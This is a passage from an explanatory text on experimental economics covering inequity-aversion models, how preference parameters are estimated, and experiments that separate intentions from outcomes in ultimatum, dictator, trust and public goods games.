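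To measure β, the experimenter can ask a dictator to choose between (20, 0) and each of a series of equal splits. A dictator who is indifferent between (20, 0) and (12, 12) values both at 12, so 20 − 20β = 12 and β = 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. If the list has only whole numbers, the choices give a range for β. For example, a dictator who prefers (20, 0) to (11, 11) but prefers (12, 12) to (20, 0) has a β between 0.4 and 0.45.

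An ordinary dictator game reveals much less about β. When the sum is fixed, each point given away lowers the dictator's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two. The model therefore predicts that dictators with β below 0.5 give nothing and those with β above 0.5 give half, but many people give an amount in between, such as a fifth.

### Did Fehr and Schmidt choose their parameters to fit?

Fehr and Schmidt used results from ultimatum games to suggest how α and β might be distributed in a population. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) reproduces their figures. The last column follows from the formula above.

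| α | Share of people | Smallest share of the pie accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | anything |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

They assumed that β is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%. They then checked whether the same distribution could account for behaviour in four other games, two market games and two public goods games.

Shaked (2005) attacked this work in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, and Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used it as a case study to argue that the field should raise its standards. They mainly argued that ultimatum data can't single out this distribution and that the distribution doesn't explain the other games. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had used a different distribution in three later papers on contracts.

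An example shows why the choice of distribution matters. In the ultimatum game, any proposer with β above 0.5 prefers to offer half, so a β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 predict the same offer. In a four-person public goods game, suppose each point contributed returns 0.3 points to every member. If the others contribute everything, a player who contributes one more point loses 0.7 points and narrows their lead over each of the others by one point, so the player contributes only if β is above 0.7. Moving 40% of the population from a β of 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore leave the ultimatum predictions unchanged but turn those people from free riders into contributors whenever the others contribute.

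In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed the distribution was the only one consistent with the ultimatum data. They had called their test "rather crude" in the original paper, and had meant only to see whether one distribution could be roughly right in several games. They also noted that Binmore and Shaked now accepted that the model did no worse than pure selfishness in the two market games and in the public goods game without punishment. Binmore and Shaked favoured an alternative in which the framing of an experiment triggers a social norm, but Fehr and Schmidt thought this could explain any result after the fact.

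In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked pointed out that the replies disputed none of their factual claims. (The other reply, Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called their critique deeply flawed.)

Fehr and Schmidt's answer deals with the accusation that they claimed too much. But if many distributions fit the first game, finding one that also roughly fits four others is weak support for the model. Their objection to social norms also applies to part of their own theory. They say that in the public goods game with punishment, enough fair-minded players willing to punish can sustain any level of contributions from nothing to everything, and they use this to argue that lower contributions among strangers don't contradict the model.

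*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) offers a way to measure this kind of freedom. The usual criteria, AIC and BIC, penalise a model for each parameter, but two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how many patterns they can fit. Cueva instead penalises a model according to how well it could have fitted every data set the experiment might have produced.

Cueva applied this to social-preference models of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Even the best of the models without a statistical account of errors described the data less efficiently than using no model at all. Only versions that made choices probabilistic did better than no model.

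### Numbers from many choices

Maximum likelihood estimation, the method used earlier for strategies, allows for errors. The researcher collects many choices between two allocations and finds the parameter values that make those choices most probable under the logit rule.

Suppose a dictator who always stays ahead can give up c points to raise the other player's payoff by 10. The dictator makes this choice ten times with c = 2 and ten times with c = 5, giving 8 times and 3 times respectively. If w is the weight on the other's payoff, the utility of giving exceeds that of keeping by 10w − c(1 − w). A first guess of w = 0.2 and λ = 1 implies a 60% probability of giving when c is 2 and 12% when c is 5. The best-fitting values, w = 0.28 and λ = 1.03, reproduce the observed 80% and 30% exactly and make the 20 choices about eight times as likely as the first guess does.

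Choices depend only on the product of λ and the scale of utility, so this calculation fixes the scale by making the two weights add up to one. Setting the weight on the dictator's own payoff to one is equally valid, and gives a weight of 0.39 on the other's payoff and a precision of 0.74. In both cases the dictator is willing to give up 0.39 points for each point the other player receives, but weights and precisions from different studies are comparable only if the studies fixed the scale in the same way. Precision also depends on the units, so the same dictator has a smaller λ if the experimenter counts payoffs in cents instead of dollars.

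### One person, everyone or a few types

A researcher can estimate these parameters separately for each person, once for everyone together, or for a few types of people. Individual estimates preserve the differences between people, but they are noisy because each rests on one person's choices. Pooling everyone's choices reduces the noise, but the result is an average that may not fit anyone. Estimating a few types with a finite mixture is a compromise. The method is the same as for strategies, except that each type has its own weights and precision instead of a rule of play.

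Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used all three methods on the same data. In two sessions three months apart, 174 students in Zurich made 117 choices between two allocations. In 39 of these they were simply dictators. One third of the dictator choices kept the student behind, another third kept the student ahead, and the rest had one option of each kind. The price of changing the other's payoff varied throughout. (In the other 78 choices, the partner had first done something kind or unkind.)

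Each student's choices put upper and lower bounds on their weights. Unless the choice was an error, a student who is behind and gives up one point to raise the other's payoff by one must have a σ above 0.5, and a student who refuses must have a σ below 0.5. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 students who switched back and forth as they had to give up more points per point of change in the other's payoff, because no stable weights could describe their choices.

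The pooled estimates describe a mild altruist who would pay about 33 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and about 10 cents when behind, and would never pay to reduce the other player's payoff. But at some prices up to 20% of students did reduce it, and the pooled model can only treat those choices as error.

With three types, the picture was different. The figures are for the first session.

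| | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | pays 86 cents to give $1 | pays 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | pays 15 cents to give $1 | pays 7 cents to give $1 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | no significant concern | pays 30 cents to take away $1 |

Bruhin and colleagues report the last figure as 78 cents, which seems to be a mistake. The estimated weight of −0.437 implies a weight of 1.437 on the student's own payoff, and 0.437/1.437 is about 0.30, or 30 cents. A willingness to pay 78 cents would require a weight of about −3.5, which is outside the range the experiment could measure.

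The study uses three types because that number sorted the students most cleanly. For almost every student, the probability of belonging to each type was close to 0 or 1. A model with two types missed the group that dislikes being behind, and adding a fourth type only split the moderate altruists.

No selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have found one. Whether someone counts as selfish depends heavily on the price of giving. Someone willing to give up at most 15 cents for each dollar another person receives would have counted as selfish in Andreoni and Miller's eight-budget sessions, where giving always cost more than that. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) review the literature and conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. The Zurich data support that conclusion only if willingness to give at very low prices counts as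 a social preference.

Bruhin and colleagues didn't need to know the students' beliefs, because nothing the other player did afterwards could affect the payoffs. But a proposer in the ultimatum game has to guess which offers the responder will accept. In 2008, Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest published a study of ultimatum games with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They asked proposers how likely each offer was to be accepted, as Manski had recommended, and used the answers to calculate the expected utility of each offer. Using these answers predicted behaviour much better than assuming that proposers' expectations were correct.

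They also added squared gaps to the Fehr-Schmidt function, so that the disutility of inequality need not be proportional to the gap. They found that the dislike of being behind grew less than proportionally with the gap, and that young and highly educated people were less averse to inequality than others.

Bellemare and colleagues found much more aversion to inequality in their Dutch study than Bruhin and colleagues did in theirs. Bruhin and colleagues suggest this may be because the model used in the Dutch study ruled out altruism and pure selfishness from the start. The difference between students and the general population may also matter. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany that used a method with fewer assumptions and found that about two thirds disliked inequality, whether it favored them or others.

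### The average estimates

Nunnari and Pozzi collected 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles published between 1999 and 2022. Giving more weight to precise estimates, they found an average α of 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64) and an average β of 0.33 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). A person with the average α would reject ultimatum offers below 24% of the pie. A person with the average β would pay up to 49 cents to give someone a dollar when ahead, but would give nothing in an ordinary dictator game.

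The raw estimates vary widely around these averages, and they depend on the task:

| | Number of estimates | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, games in which others also act | 60 | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.14 to 4.50 |
| α, individual choices | 85 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.46 to 1.60 |
| β, games in which others also act | 40 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −1.27 to 0.80 |
| β, individual choices | 104 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −2.12 to 0.97 |

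A negative α means that people value the other person's payoff even when they themselves have less. More than half of the estimates from individual choices, where nobody else's actions matter, were negative. The higher estimates from games probably include anger at how the other player behaved, as Nunnari and Pozzi suggest, so α in an ultimatum game does not measure envy alone.

The estimates also gave little support to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Of the 140 pairs of estimates, only 57 had α above β. The weighted average of α is higher than that of β, as expected, but the difference is not statistically significant. Correcting for possible publication bias reverses the order (0.34 for α and 0.40 for β), though Nunnari and Pozzi found no compelling evidence of such bias.

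Almost none of the variation in the estimates of α came from sampling error. About 58% of it was between studies and 42% was between estimates from the same study. The average of 0.47 therefore partly reflects which tasks researchers chose, and a new study with a different mix of tasks could easily produce a different figure.

### Leaving out a concern for efficiency

Many people will also accept some inequality to make the total payoff larger, which economists call a concern for efficiency. In a linear model with two players, this is equivalent to altruism. If a player puts a weight of 1 on their own payoff and k on the total, their own payoff has a weight of 1 + k overall and the other player's has a weight of k. With k = 2, these weights are 3 and 2, so the other player's payoff has a weight of 0.4 once they are scaled to add up to one.

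Suppose this person chooses between (20, 0) and (12, 12). Both are worth 12 to them, so the switching point gives β = 0.4, even though they don't mind inequality at all. The estimate then predicts the wrong choice between (10, 10) and (9, 15). Anyone with an α of zero or more picks the equal split, because the other option pays less and leaves them behind. This person, who cares about efficiency, values the options at 10 and 11.4 and picks (9, 15). A researcher who fits the Fehr-Schmidt model without allowing a negative α has to treat that choice as a mistake. Many such choices lower the estimated λ, which wrongly suggests that the person is careless when they have a clear aim.

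Allowing α to be negative fixes the predictions but leaves the interpretation ambiguous. Consider someone who puts a weight of 0.8 on their own payoff and 0.2 on the other person's, and also loses 0.2 for each point of inequality in either direction. When this person is behind, the altruism and the envy cancel out, and only their own payoff counts. When they are ahead, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who feels no altruism or envy but has a guilt parameter of 0.4 has the same weights in both cases. As long as utility is linear, the two people will therefore make the same choices between allocations for two people.

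Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to separate these motives by varying the payoffs more widely and letting utility be curved. In their experiment, 73 students chose between two allocations in which each player's payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 utility functions on these data. The best had seven parameters:

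U = v · (Δx)^γ₁ + a · (Δy)^γ₂ − α · max(y − x, 0)^γ₃ − β · max(x − y, 0)^γ₃

Δx is how much more an option gives the chooser than the alternative does, and Δy is the same difference for the other player. On average, the weight on the chooser's own payoff (v) was 0.68, altruism (a) was 0.05, envy was 0.02 and guilt was 0.26. About two thirds of the students had more guilt than envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But when the students predicted other people's choices, their initial beliefs were closer to that assumption, with envy at 0.20 and guilt at −0.04.

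The standard models did poorly by comparison. Of the 526 functions, Charness-Rabin (without reciprocity) ranked 268th, Fehr-Schmidt 292nd and Bolton-Ockenfels 454th. But this ranking used BIC, which measures flexibility by the number of parameters, a practice Cueva criticises. The best function overall was also not the best for many of the students. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two functions instead of one, the second fitted 37 of the 73 students better.

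They also report that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. They based that figure on only 30 students, after excluding those who put a negative weight on either payoff. It also leaves out guilt, which gives people a further reason to help when they are ahead. The students received course credit instead of money. They also knew they might meet the same partner again, so some of their generosity may have been strategic.

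The split between altruism and guilt is less certain than the predictions. Altruism can be separated from guilt and envy only because the function is curved. If all three exponents were one, it would be linear, and altruism could again stand in for both. Stanley and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who each made 60 choices. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.39 for the exponent on the chooser's own payoff and 0.37 for the exponent on inequality.

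## Do people respond to intentions or only to outcomes?

A responder in the ultimatum game may reject 2 dollars out of 10 because she dislikes getting so much less than the proposer. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her, so she rejects if her α is above 1/3. But she may instead have no objection to unequal payoffs and want to punish the proposer for being greedy. Economists call this second motive intention-based reciprocity, rewarding or punishing others for the intentions their moves reveal and not only for the resulting payoffs.

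In an ordinary ultimatum game, every low offer is both unequal and greedy, so an observer can't learn from more rejections whether responders are reacting to the inequality or the greed. To separate these motives, an experimenter has to change what the proposer could have done while keeping the responder's options the same.

### Kindness as a number

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, defined kindness by comparing what a player gives the other with what the player could have given. The comparison takes the move that the player expects from the other as fixed. The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least that the player could give, ignoring options that waste money. Then

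kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff)

U = own payoff + (the other's perceived kindness) × (1 + own kindness)

Players gain utility from being kind to someone they think is being kind to them, and from hurting someone they think is being unkind. A player judges the other's kindness by what the player expects the other to do and what the player thinks the other expects in return. Utility therefore depends on beliefs as well as payoffs, which ordinary utility functions don't allow.

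In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who expects cooperation can give the partner 7 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The equitable payoff is 3.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 3.5/7 = 1/2 and defecting has −1/2. A player who expects defection can give 12 or 4, and the kindness values are again 1/2 and −1/2.

Kindness always lies between −1 and 1/2, so it can't outweigh the 5 points a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. It can outweigh a small enough gain, so the table divides all the payoffs by 20.

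| What both players expect | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10 | 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 |
| Both defect | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 | 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 |
| Partner has to cooperate | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria. By contrast, an altruist with these payoffs who cooperates with a cooperator also cooperates with a defector. In the last row, the partner has no choice, so their cooperation shows no kindness and the player defects. The player's options and payoffs are the same as in the first row, and the only difference is that the partner could not have defected.

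Rabin didn't specify what unit the payoffs are in, so the model can't say at what stakes real people would stop cooperating.

### Sequential games, mixed motives and types

Rabin's theory covers players who move simultaneously. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it to games in which players take turns, so that a player reassesses the other's kindness after each move. They kept the idea that people respond only to intentions.

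Their theory often has several equilibria, some of them odd. *Testing Theories of Fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2000) gives an example in which one player can take up to 6 of another's 12 points, and the victim can then pay to punish. Suppose both expect the victim to spend 6 points punishing a theft of 5, but nothing punishing a theft of 6. The victim then ends up with 6 points after the larger theft and only 1 after the smaller one. Taking more therefore counts as kinder, which justifies punishing only the smaller theft.

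Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher's model combines intentions with outcomes. A player compares the two payoffs and multiplies the difference by a factor for how responsible the other player was for it. The factor is 1 when the other player could reasonably have been kinder, and can be smaller when they could not. If the factor is still 1 when the other player had no choice, the player responds only to outcomes, and if it is zero, only to intentions.

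David K. Levine proposed a different explanation in 1998, in which people respond to the type of person a move reveals. The weight that a player puts on the other's payoff is

(a + λ · b) / (1 + λ)

where a is the player's own altruism, b is the altruism the player believes the other has, and λ (here not the precision of choice) is how much the other's type matters. Take a responder with a = 0 and λ = 0.5 who receives an offer of 2 out of 10. If the offer suggests a spiteful proposer with b = −0.9, the weight is −0.3. Accepting is then worth 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4, so the responder rejects. If a die chose the offer, it reveals nothing about the proposer, and a responder who assumes b = 0 accepts.

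Experiments that remove the proposer's choice therefore can't separate Levine's theory from the others. An experimenter could separate them by telling the responder that the proposer had been spiteful to someone else, then letting a die choose the offer. Levine's theory would still predict punishment, while a theory based purely on intentions wouldn't.

### When nobody chose the offer

Sally Blount ran an early experiment of this kind in 1995. Responders stated the lowest share of $10 they would accept. Their minimum averaged about $2.90 when the proposer chose the offer and would keep the rest, about $2.10 when a third person with no stake chose it, and about $1.20 when a random device chose it.

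Falk and colleagues caution that people in the treatment with a human proposer had to decide as both proposer and responder before learning their role, which may have affected what they demanded. They also caution that some participants may have noticed the deception used in another treatment.

Falk and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid these problems and to cover rewards as well as punishments. Two players started with 12 points each. The first could take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, and the experimenter tripled any gift. The second could then transfer points back or spend points to punish the first, who lost 3 points for each point spent. The second player stated a response to every possible first move in advance.

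In one treatment, 33 second movers responded to moves that people chose. In the other, the experimenter rolled dice in front of each of 23 second movers to determine the first move. The dice selected each move as often, on average, as people had in an earlier experiment, and both groups saw those frequencies. Otherwise, second movers might have been angry that the dice were unfair.

The table shows how much second movers changed the first mover's payoff, on average.

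| | Takes 6 | Takes 3 | Does nothing | Gives 3 | Gives 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person chose | −8.1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.6 | +6.6 |
| Dice chose | −1.4 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In a regression, each extra point that a first mover gave raised the second mover's response by 1.20 points when a person chose the amount and by 0.30 points when dice determined it. Removing the intention therefore reduced the response by about three quarters. It is less certain whether second movers responded at all to amounts set by dice, because the 0.30 estimate has a standard error of 0.16 and differs from zero only at the 10% level.

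Individual responses changed too. When dice made the choice, 30% of second movers never rewarded or punished anything, but when a person chose, everyone rewarded or punished at least once. Each pair played only once, so second movers could not have been doing this to gain cooperation later.

Several earlier experiments found little or no effect of intentions on rewards. Falk and colleagues suggest this was partly because first movers in some of those experiments could be more or less kind but could not do harm. In others, returning a favour raised the total payoff, so people who care about efficiency would have done it anyway.

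### The offer that the proposer didn't make

Experimenters can also let the proposer choose and vary the alternative to a given offer. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) had people play four small ultimatum games. The proposer could offer either 8/2 (8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder) or one other split, which differed between games. Accepting or rejecting 8/2 led to the same payoffs in every game, so a theory based only on outcomes predicts the same rejection rate for 8/2 in all four.

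The kindness columns below show how kind the 8/2 offer is under each of the two theories, assuming that the proposer expects the responder to accept either split. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in points and don't divide by the range.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who reject 8/2 | Kindness, Rabin | Kindness, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
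| 2/8 | 27% | −0.5 | −3 |
| None (8/2 again) | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 10/0 | 9% | +0.5 | +1 |

Rejections fell from 44% to 18% when the proposer had no alternative, and to half that when the alternative was even worse for the responder. This is strong evidence against theories based only on outcomes. The 18% rejection rate when the proposer had no alternative is also evidence against theories based only on intentions, although some of those rejections may be mistakes.

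The two kindness measures fit the second row poorly. Responders rejected the offer less often than in the first row, but Rabin's measure is the same in both rows, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's makes the offer twice as unkind in the second. Responders apparently didn't blame a proposer for refusing to take the smaller share. Falk and Fischbacher's model allows for this by lowering the responsibility factor when the only kinder option would have put the proposer behind.

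Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, ran the game with the 5/5 alternative on its own and got a different result. When proposers chose 8/2, 8 of 39 responders (21%) rejected it. When a coin flip determined the offer, 3 of 13 (23%) rejected it. Cox and Deck conclude that negative reciprocity doesn't explain the rejections in their experiment.

With only 13 responders in the coin treatment, however, the 95% interval for the effect of intentions runs from about −29 to +24 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

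Cox and Deck think context is a likely cause of the low rejection rate of 21%. Responders in the four-game experiment made all their decisions together, and seeing the same offer beside different alternatives may have drawn their attention to what the proposer could have done. Cox and Deck's experiment also kept decisions secret from the experimenter, which may have weakened any wish to be seen punishing greed. Letting responders see the offer before deciding doesn't explain the low rate, because only 5 of another 30 rejected 8/2 when they had to decide in advance.

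In 2007, Gary Charness and David I. Levine (not the Levine who proposed the theory of types) separated the act from the result in another way. An employer chose a higher or lower wage, and chance then raised or lowered it. A generous choice followed by bad luck could leave a worker with the same wage as a stingy choice followed by good luck. Workers who ended up with that wage treated the employer better if the employer had chosen generously. Unlike in a game with random offers, the worker was always responding to a person who had made a real choice. But workers could infer the employer's type from that choice as well as the employer's intention, so the theory of types also fits the result.

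### Subtracting what people would have given anyway

In the trust game, a trustee may return money out of gratitude, or because they would have shared it with anyone. In 2004, James Cox used three games to separate these motives. The first was an ordinary trust game in which investors could send up to 10 dollars. The second was a dictator game in which investors could send money but trustees could return nothing. The third was also a dictator game, but the player in the trustee's position decided how much to send. The experimenter gave each pair in this game the same amounts that a pair in the trust game had held after the investment.

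Investors sent $5.97 on average in the trust game and $3.63 in the dictator version. Cox attributes the $2.34 difference to trust. Trustees returned $4.94 on average in the trust game, while dictators who had the same amounts gave $2.06, so $2.88, or 58% of the return, counts as reciprocity.

The subtraction assumes that different groups of players have similar preferences and that the games differ only in the investor's choice. A trustee may also feel that part of the money still belongs to the investor, or may not want to disappoint someone who expects a return. Either motive would add to the 2.88 without being quite the same as rewarding kindness.

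Dollars are also an imperfect measure of a motive's strength. Suppose a trustee who is ahead puts a weight of 0.48 on the other player's payoff. In the dictator game, where giving a dollar costs a dollar, this trustee keeps everything. If gratitude raises the weight to 0.52, the trustee starts sharing. Cox's method then attributes the whole return to reciprocity, although gratitude accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.52.

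Cox and Deck used the same method with a simpler trust game. The investor could leave both players with $5 or let the trustee choose between two splits: $7.50 for the investor and $12.50 for the trustee, or nothing for the investor and $20 for the trustee. Doubling the payoffs didn't affect whether they found reciprocity, but changing the social distance did. They varied social distance by changing whether the experimenter could link decisions to people.

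### Reciprocity that looks like a concern for welfare

In some games, explanations based on intentions and on outcomes predict almost the same moves, even with a varied set of choices. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) had 96 students in Zurich play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30, and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 5. Every student stated what they would do as first mover and how they would respond to each first move. They also estimated how likely others were to cooperate in each case.

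When moving second, 36 students cooperated only if the first mover had cooperated. Reciprocity can explain this, but so can the Charness-Rabin model without reciprocity. After cooperation, the second mover chooses between 30 each and taking 50 while leaving the other player 5. They prefer 30 each if the weight they put on the other player's payoff when ahead (ρ) is above 4/9. After defection, they choose between 10 each and getting 5 while giving the other player 50. They prefer 10 each if their weight on the other player's payoff when behind (σ) is below 1/9. Someone with ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05 would therefore cooperate only with cooperators, even though they ignore intentions.

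Miettinen and colleagues call this the conditional-welfare model. Their reciprocity model adds one parameter, which lowers σ when the first mover has defected. A student who answers defection with defection could therefore still have a fairly high σ as a first mover and be willing to risk exploitation. The table shows the share of students whose three choices each model can explain. The last column comes from Cueva's reanalysis, which replaced the students' own beliefs with the actual frequencies of cooperation. Homo moralis is a model of people who give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

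| Model | Parameters | With each student's own beliefs | With the same beliefs for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 28% | 14% |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 22% |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 82% | 56% |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 83% | Not tested separately |
| Homo moralis | 1 | 83% | 55% |

Adding reciprocity explained the choices of one more student. This small advantage came from differences in what students expected as first movers, and disappeared when everyone had the same expectations. Cueva left the reciprocity model out because, when players share the same beliefs, it predicts the same choices as conditional welfare. Miettinen and colleagues also left out Levine's theory, because 96 students were too few to identify it.

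We can't tell from these data whether conditional cooperators respond to intentions, because the first mover's choice always changes both the intention and which player stands to earn more, as a low offer does in the ultimatum game. If dice had made the first move, conditional welfare would predict the same responses as before, while the reciprocity model would predict more cooperation after a defection than when a player chose it.

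### How large the effects are

In structural models that include both intentions and relative payoffs, intentions usually change the weight a player puts on the other's payoff by less than being ahead or behind does. In Charness and Rabin's 2002 estimates, the average weight was about 0.42 when the player was ahead and 0.02 when behind, and it fell by about 0.11 if the other player had misbehaved. A player who was ahead would therefore pay up to 72 cents to give the other a dollar, but only up to 45 cents if the other had misbehaved.

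Bruhin and colleagues found smaller effects when people chose after seeing a partner's move. People who were ahead started with an average weight of about 0.25 on their partner's payoff. A kind move raised the average weight by about 0.07, and an unkind one lowered it by about 0.04.

These shifts can't be compared directly with the three quarters of the response that disappeared when dice replaced people, because the two figures measure different things. Even a small shift can change many decisions if people are close to indifferent. The strongly altruistic 40% of Bruhin and colleagues' students have a weight of 0.46 when ahead. Adding 0.07 takes it above 0.5, the point at which a player starts to return money one for one. In the experiment with dice, 35% of second movers rewarded at least one gift when the dice had chosen it, compared with 61% when a person had.

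The same arithmetic doesn't explain punishment. Rejecting an 8/2 offer requires a weight below −1/3. The 12% of Bruhin and colleagues' students who dislike being behind have a weight of −0.44, so they would reject the offer no matter who chose it. That share is not far from the 18% who rejected when the proposer had no alternative. The two altruistic types have positive weights when behind, and lowering those by 0.04 or even 0.11 leaves them well above −1/3. The average shifts therefore can't explain why rejections rise to 44% when the proposer could have offered an even split. Either some people react to greed far more strongly than the average, or the unkind moves in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment provoked less anger than a greedy offer does.

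## Do preferences estimated in one game predict play in another?

Under the inequity-aversion model, a student whose envy parameter α is 0.75 in an ultimatum game has the same α in every other game. Researchers can test this by giving the student the same task again months later. They can also change the task but keep its structure, for example by offering a dictator new prices of giving. The hardest test is to predict the student's moves in a different game.

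A person's choices in one game can be stable over time without predicting their choices in another. For example, someone might divide money the same way every year, yet respond to a partner's trust in a way those divisions don't predict.

### What noise does to a correlation

Researchers often measure transfer between games with a correlation, and measurement error alone lowers it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

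Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between people rather than from slips and guesses. Suppose that guilt and contributions to a public good have a true correlation of 0.5, and that each measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25. In a sample of 61 people, a correlation has to be about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size would miss the relationship about half the time.

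The same applies when people repeat a task. If their preferences haven't changed, the true correlation between sessions is 1 and the observed correlation equals the task's reliability. An observed correlation of 0.5 could therefore come from stable preferences measured with noise, or from preferences that changed between sessions and were measured without error.

### The same people in four games

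Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had 72 students play four games once each, without learning any results until the end. They estimated envy (α) from an ultimatum game and guilt (β) from a modified dictator game, using the switching points described earlier. Eleven students didn't have a unique switching point in one of these tasks, which left 61.

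Blanco and colleagues then used α and β to predict four other decisions: the student's offer in the ultimatum game, a contribution to a two-person public good that returned 70p to each player for every pound contributed, and two decisions in a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player £14 and mutual defection £10, while a lone defector got £17 and the cooperator £7.

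In the model, a second mover facing a cooperator gets a utility of 17 − 10β from defecting and 14 from cooperating, so the model predicts defection when β is below 0.3.

| Decision | Predicted for | Number predicted | Number who did it | Rate among those predicted | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contributes nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
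| Cooperates as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Defects on a cooperator | β below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 80% | 54% |

In the first three rows, the predicted and actual numbers do not differ statistically significantly. But nearly half of the choices in those rows came from students the model had not picked out. Students with high guilt were not significantly more likely than others to offer half, and envy made no difference to whether first movers cooperated. In the last row, by contrast, guilt helped to predict which students would defect on a cooperator, but almost twice as many defected as the model predicted.

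Even the group results depend on generous assumptions about beliefs. The threshold for first movers assumes they expected 67% of second movers to return cooperation, as the estimates of β imply, but only 38% returned it. Under the model, all proposers should have offered half if they had known how responders would behave.

Fitting a single α and β to everyone's decisions would have hidden these problems. When Blanco and colleagues did this, they estimated an α of 0.91 and a β of 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution.

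Still, the students' four decisions were related. Nine of the 61 students cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma, offered half and contributed at least half their money, and eleven did none of these things. If the decisions had been unrelated, about 8 students would have fallen into these two groups combined, instead of 20.

### Repeating the task, then changing it

Bruhin and colleagues brought their Zurich students back after three months to make the same 117 choices. Of the 160 students in the analysis, 76% fell into the same preference type both times, compared with about 40% expected if they had been reassigned at random in the same proportions. The type averse to being behind was the least stable, since 57% of the students assigned to it in the second session had been in it in the first. Leaving out the 14 inconsistent students probably makes preferences look somewhat more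 stable than they are among students in general.

Between the sessions, the average weights that people put on the other player's payoff barely changed when that player had done nothing kind or unkind. The extra weight they gave to a kind player's payoff fell significantly.

In the second session, the same students also played ten trust games as the trustee. If the investor trusted them, they could keep 1,200 points and leave the investor with nothing, or give the investor 900 by giving up between 0 and 900 of their own points, depending on the game. Personality, cognitive skills and demographic characteristics explained 5.9% of the variation in whether they returned trust. Adding predictions based on each student's type raised this to 34.9%.

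That increase overstates how well types predict differences between people, because the predictions also use the cost of returning trust. People return trust less often when it costs more, and personality and age can't explain that variation because they don't change with the cost. A fairer comparison would be with a model that gives everyone the same preferences but accounts for the cost. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) made that kind of comparison in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* and found that a model with three types predicted new behaviour substantially better than one with a single representative person.

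Their types appeared in four data sets and were stable over time, but they differed from the Zurich types. One was averse to inequality, one was altruistic and one was mostly selfish. So the finding that three types are enough has held up better than any particular description of the types.

Some predictions for the Zurich types were also wrong. A moderate altruist willing to pay 15 cents to give a dollar should return 900 points only if it costs less than about 135, and students averse to being behind should never return trust. Both types often returned trust at low and medium costs. In two further games, students could pay to reward or punish a partner. The model predicted that neither altruistic type would ever punish, but both did after a partner's unkind choice.

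Other studies cover longer periods. *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time* (2014) followed the same people in rural Vietnam from 2005 to 2011. On four occasions they could contribute to a public good, either with money or labour for a bridge or with money in a public goods game. Their contributions were strongly correlated across these occasions. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues ran dictator, trust and public goods games online over more than a year, and concluded that part of people's preferences about dividing payoffs is stable across both games and time.

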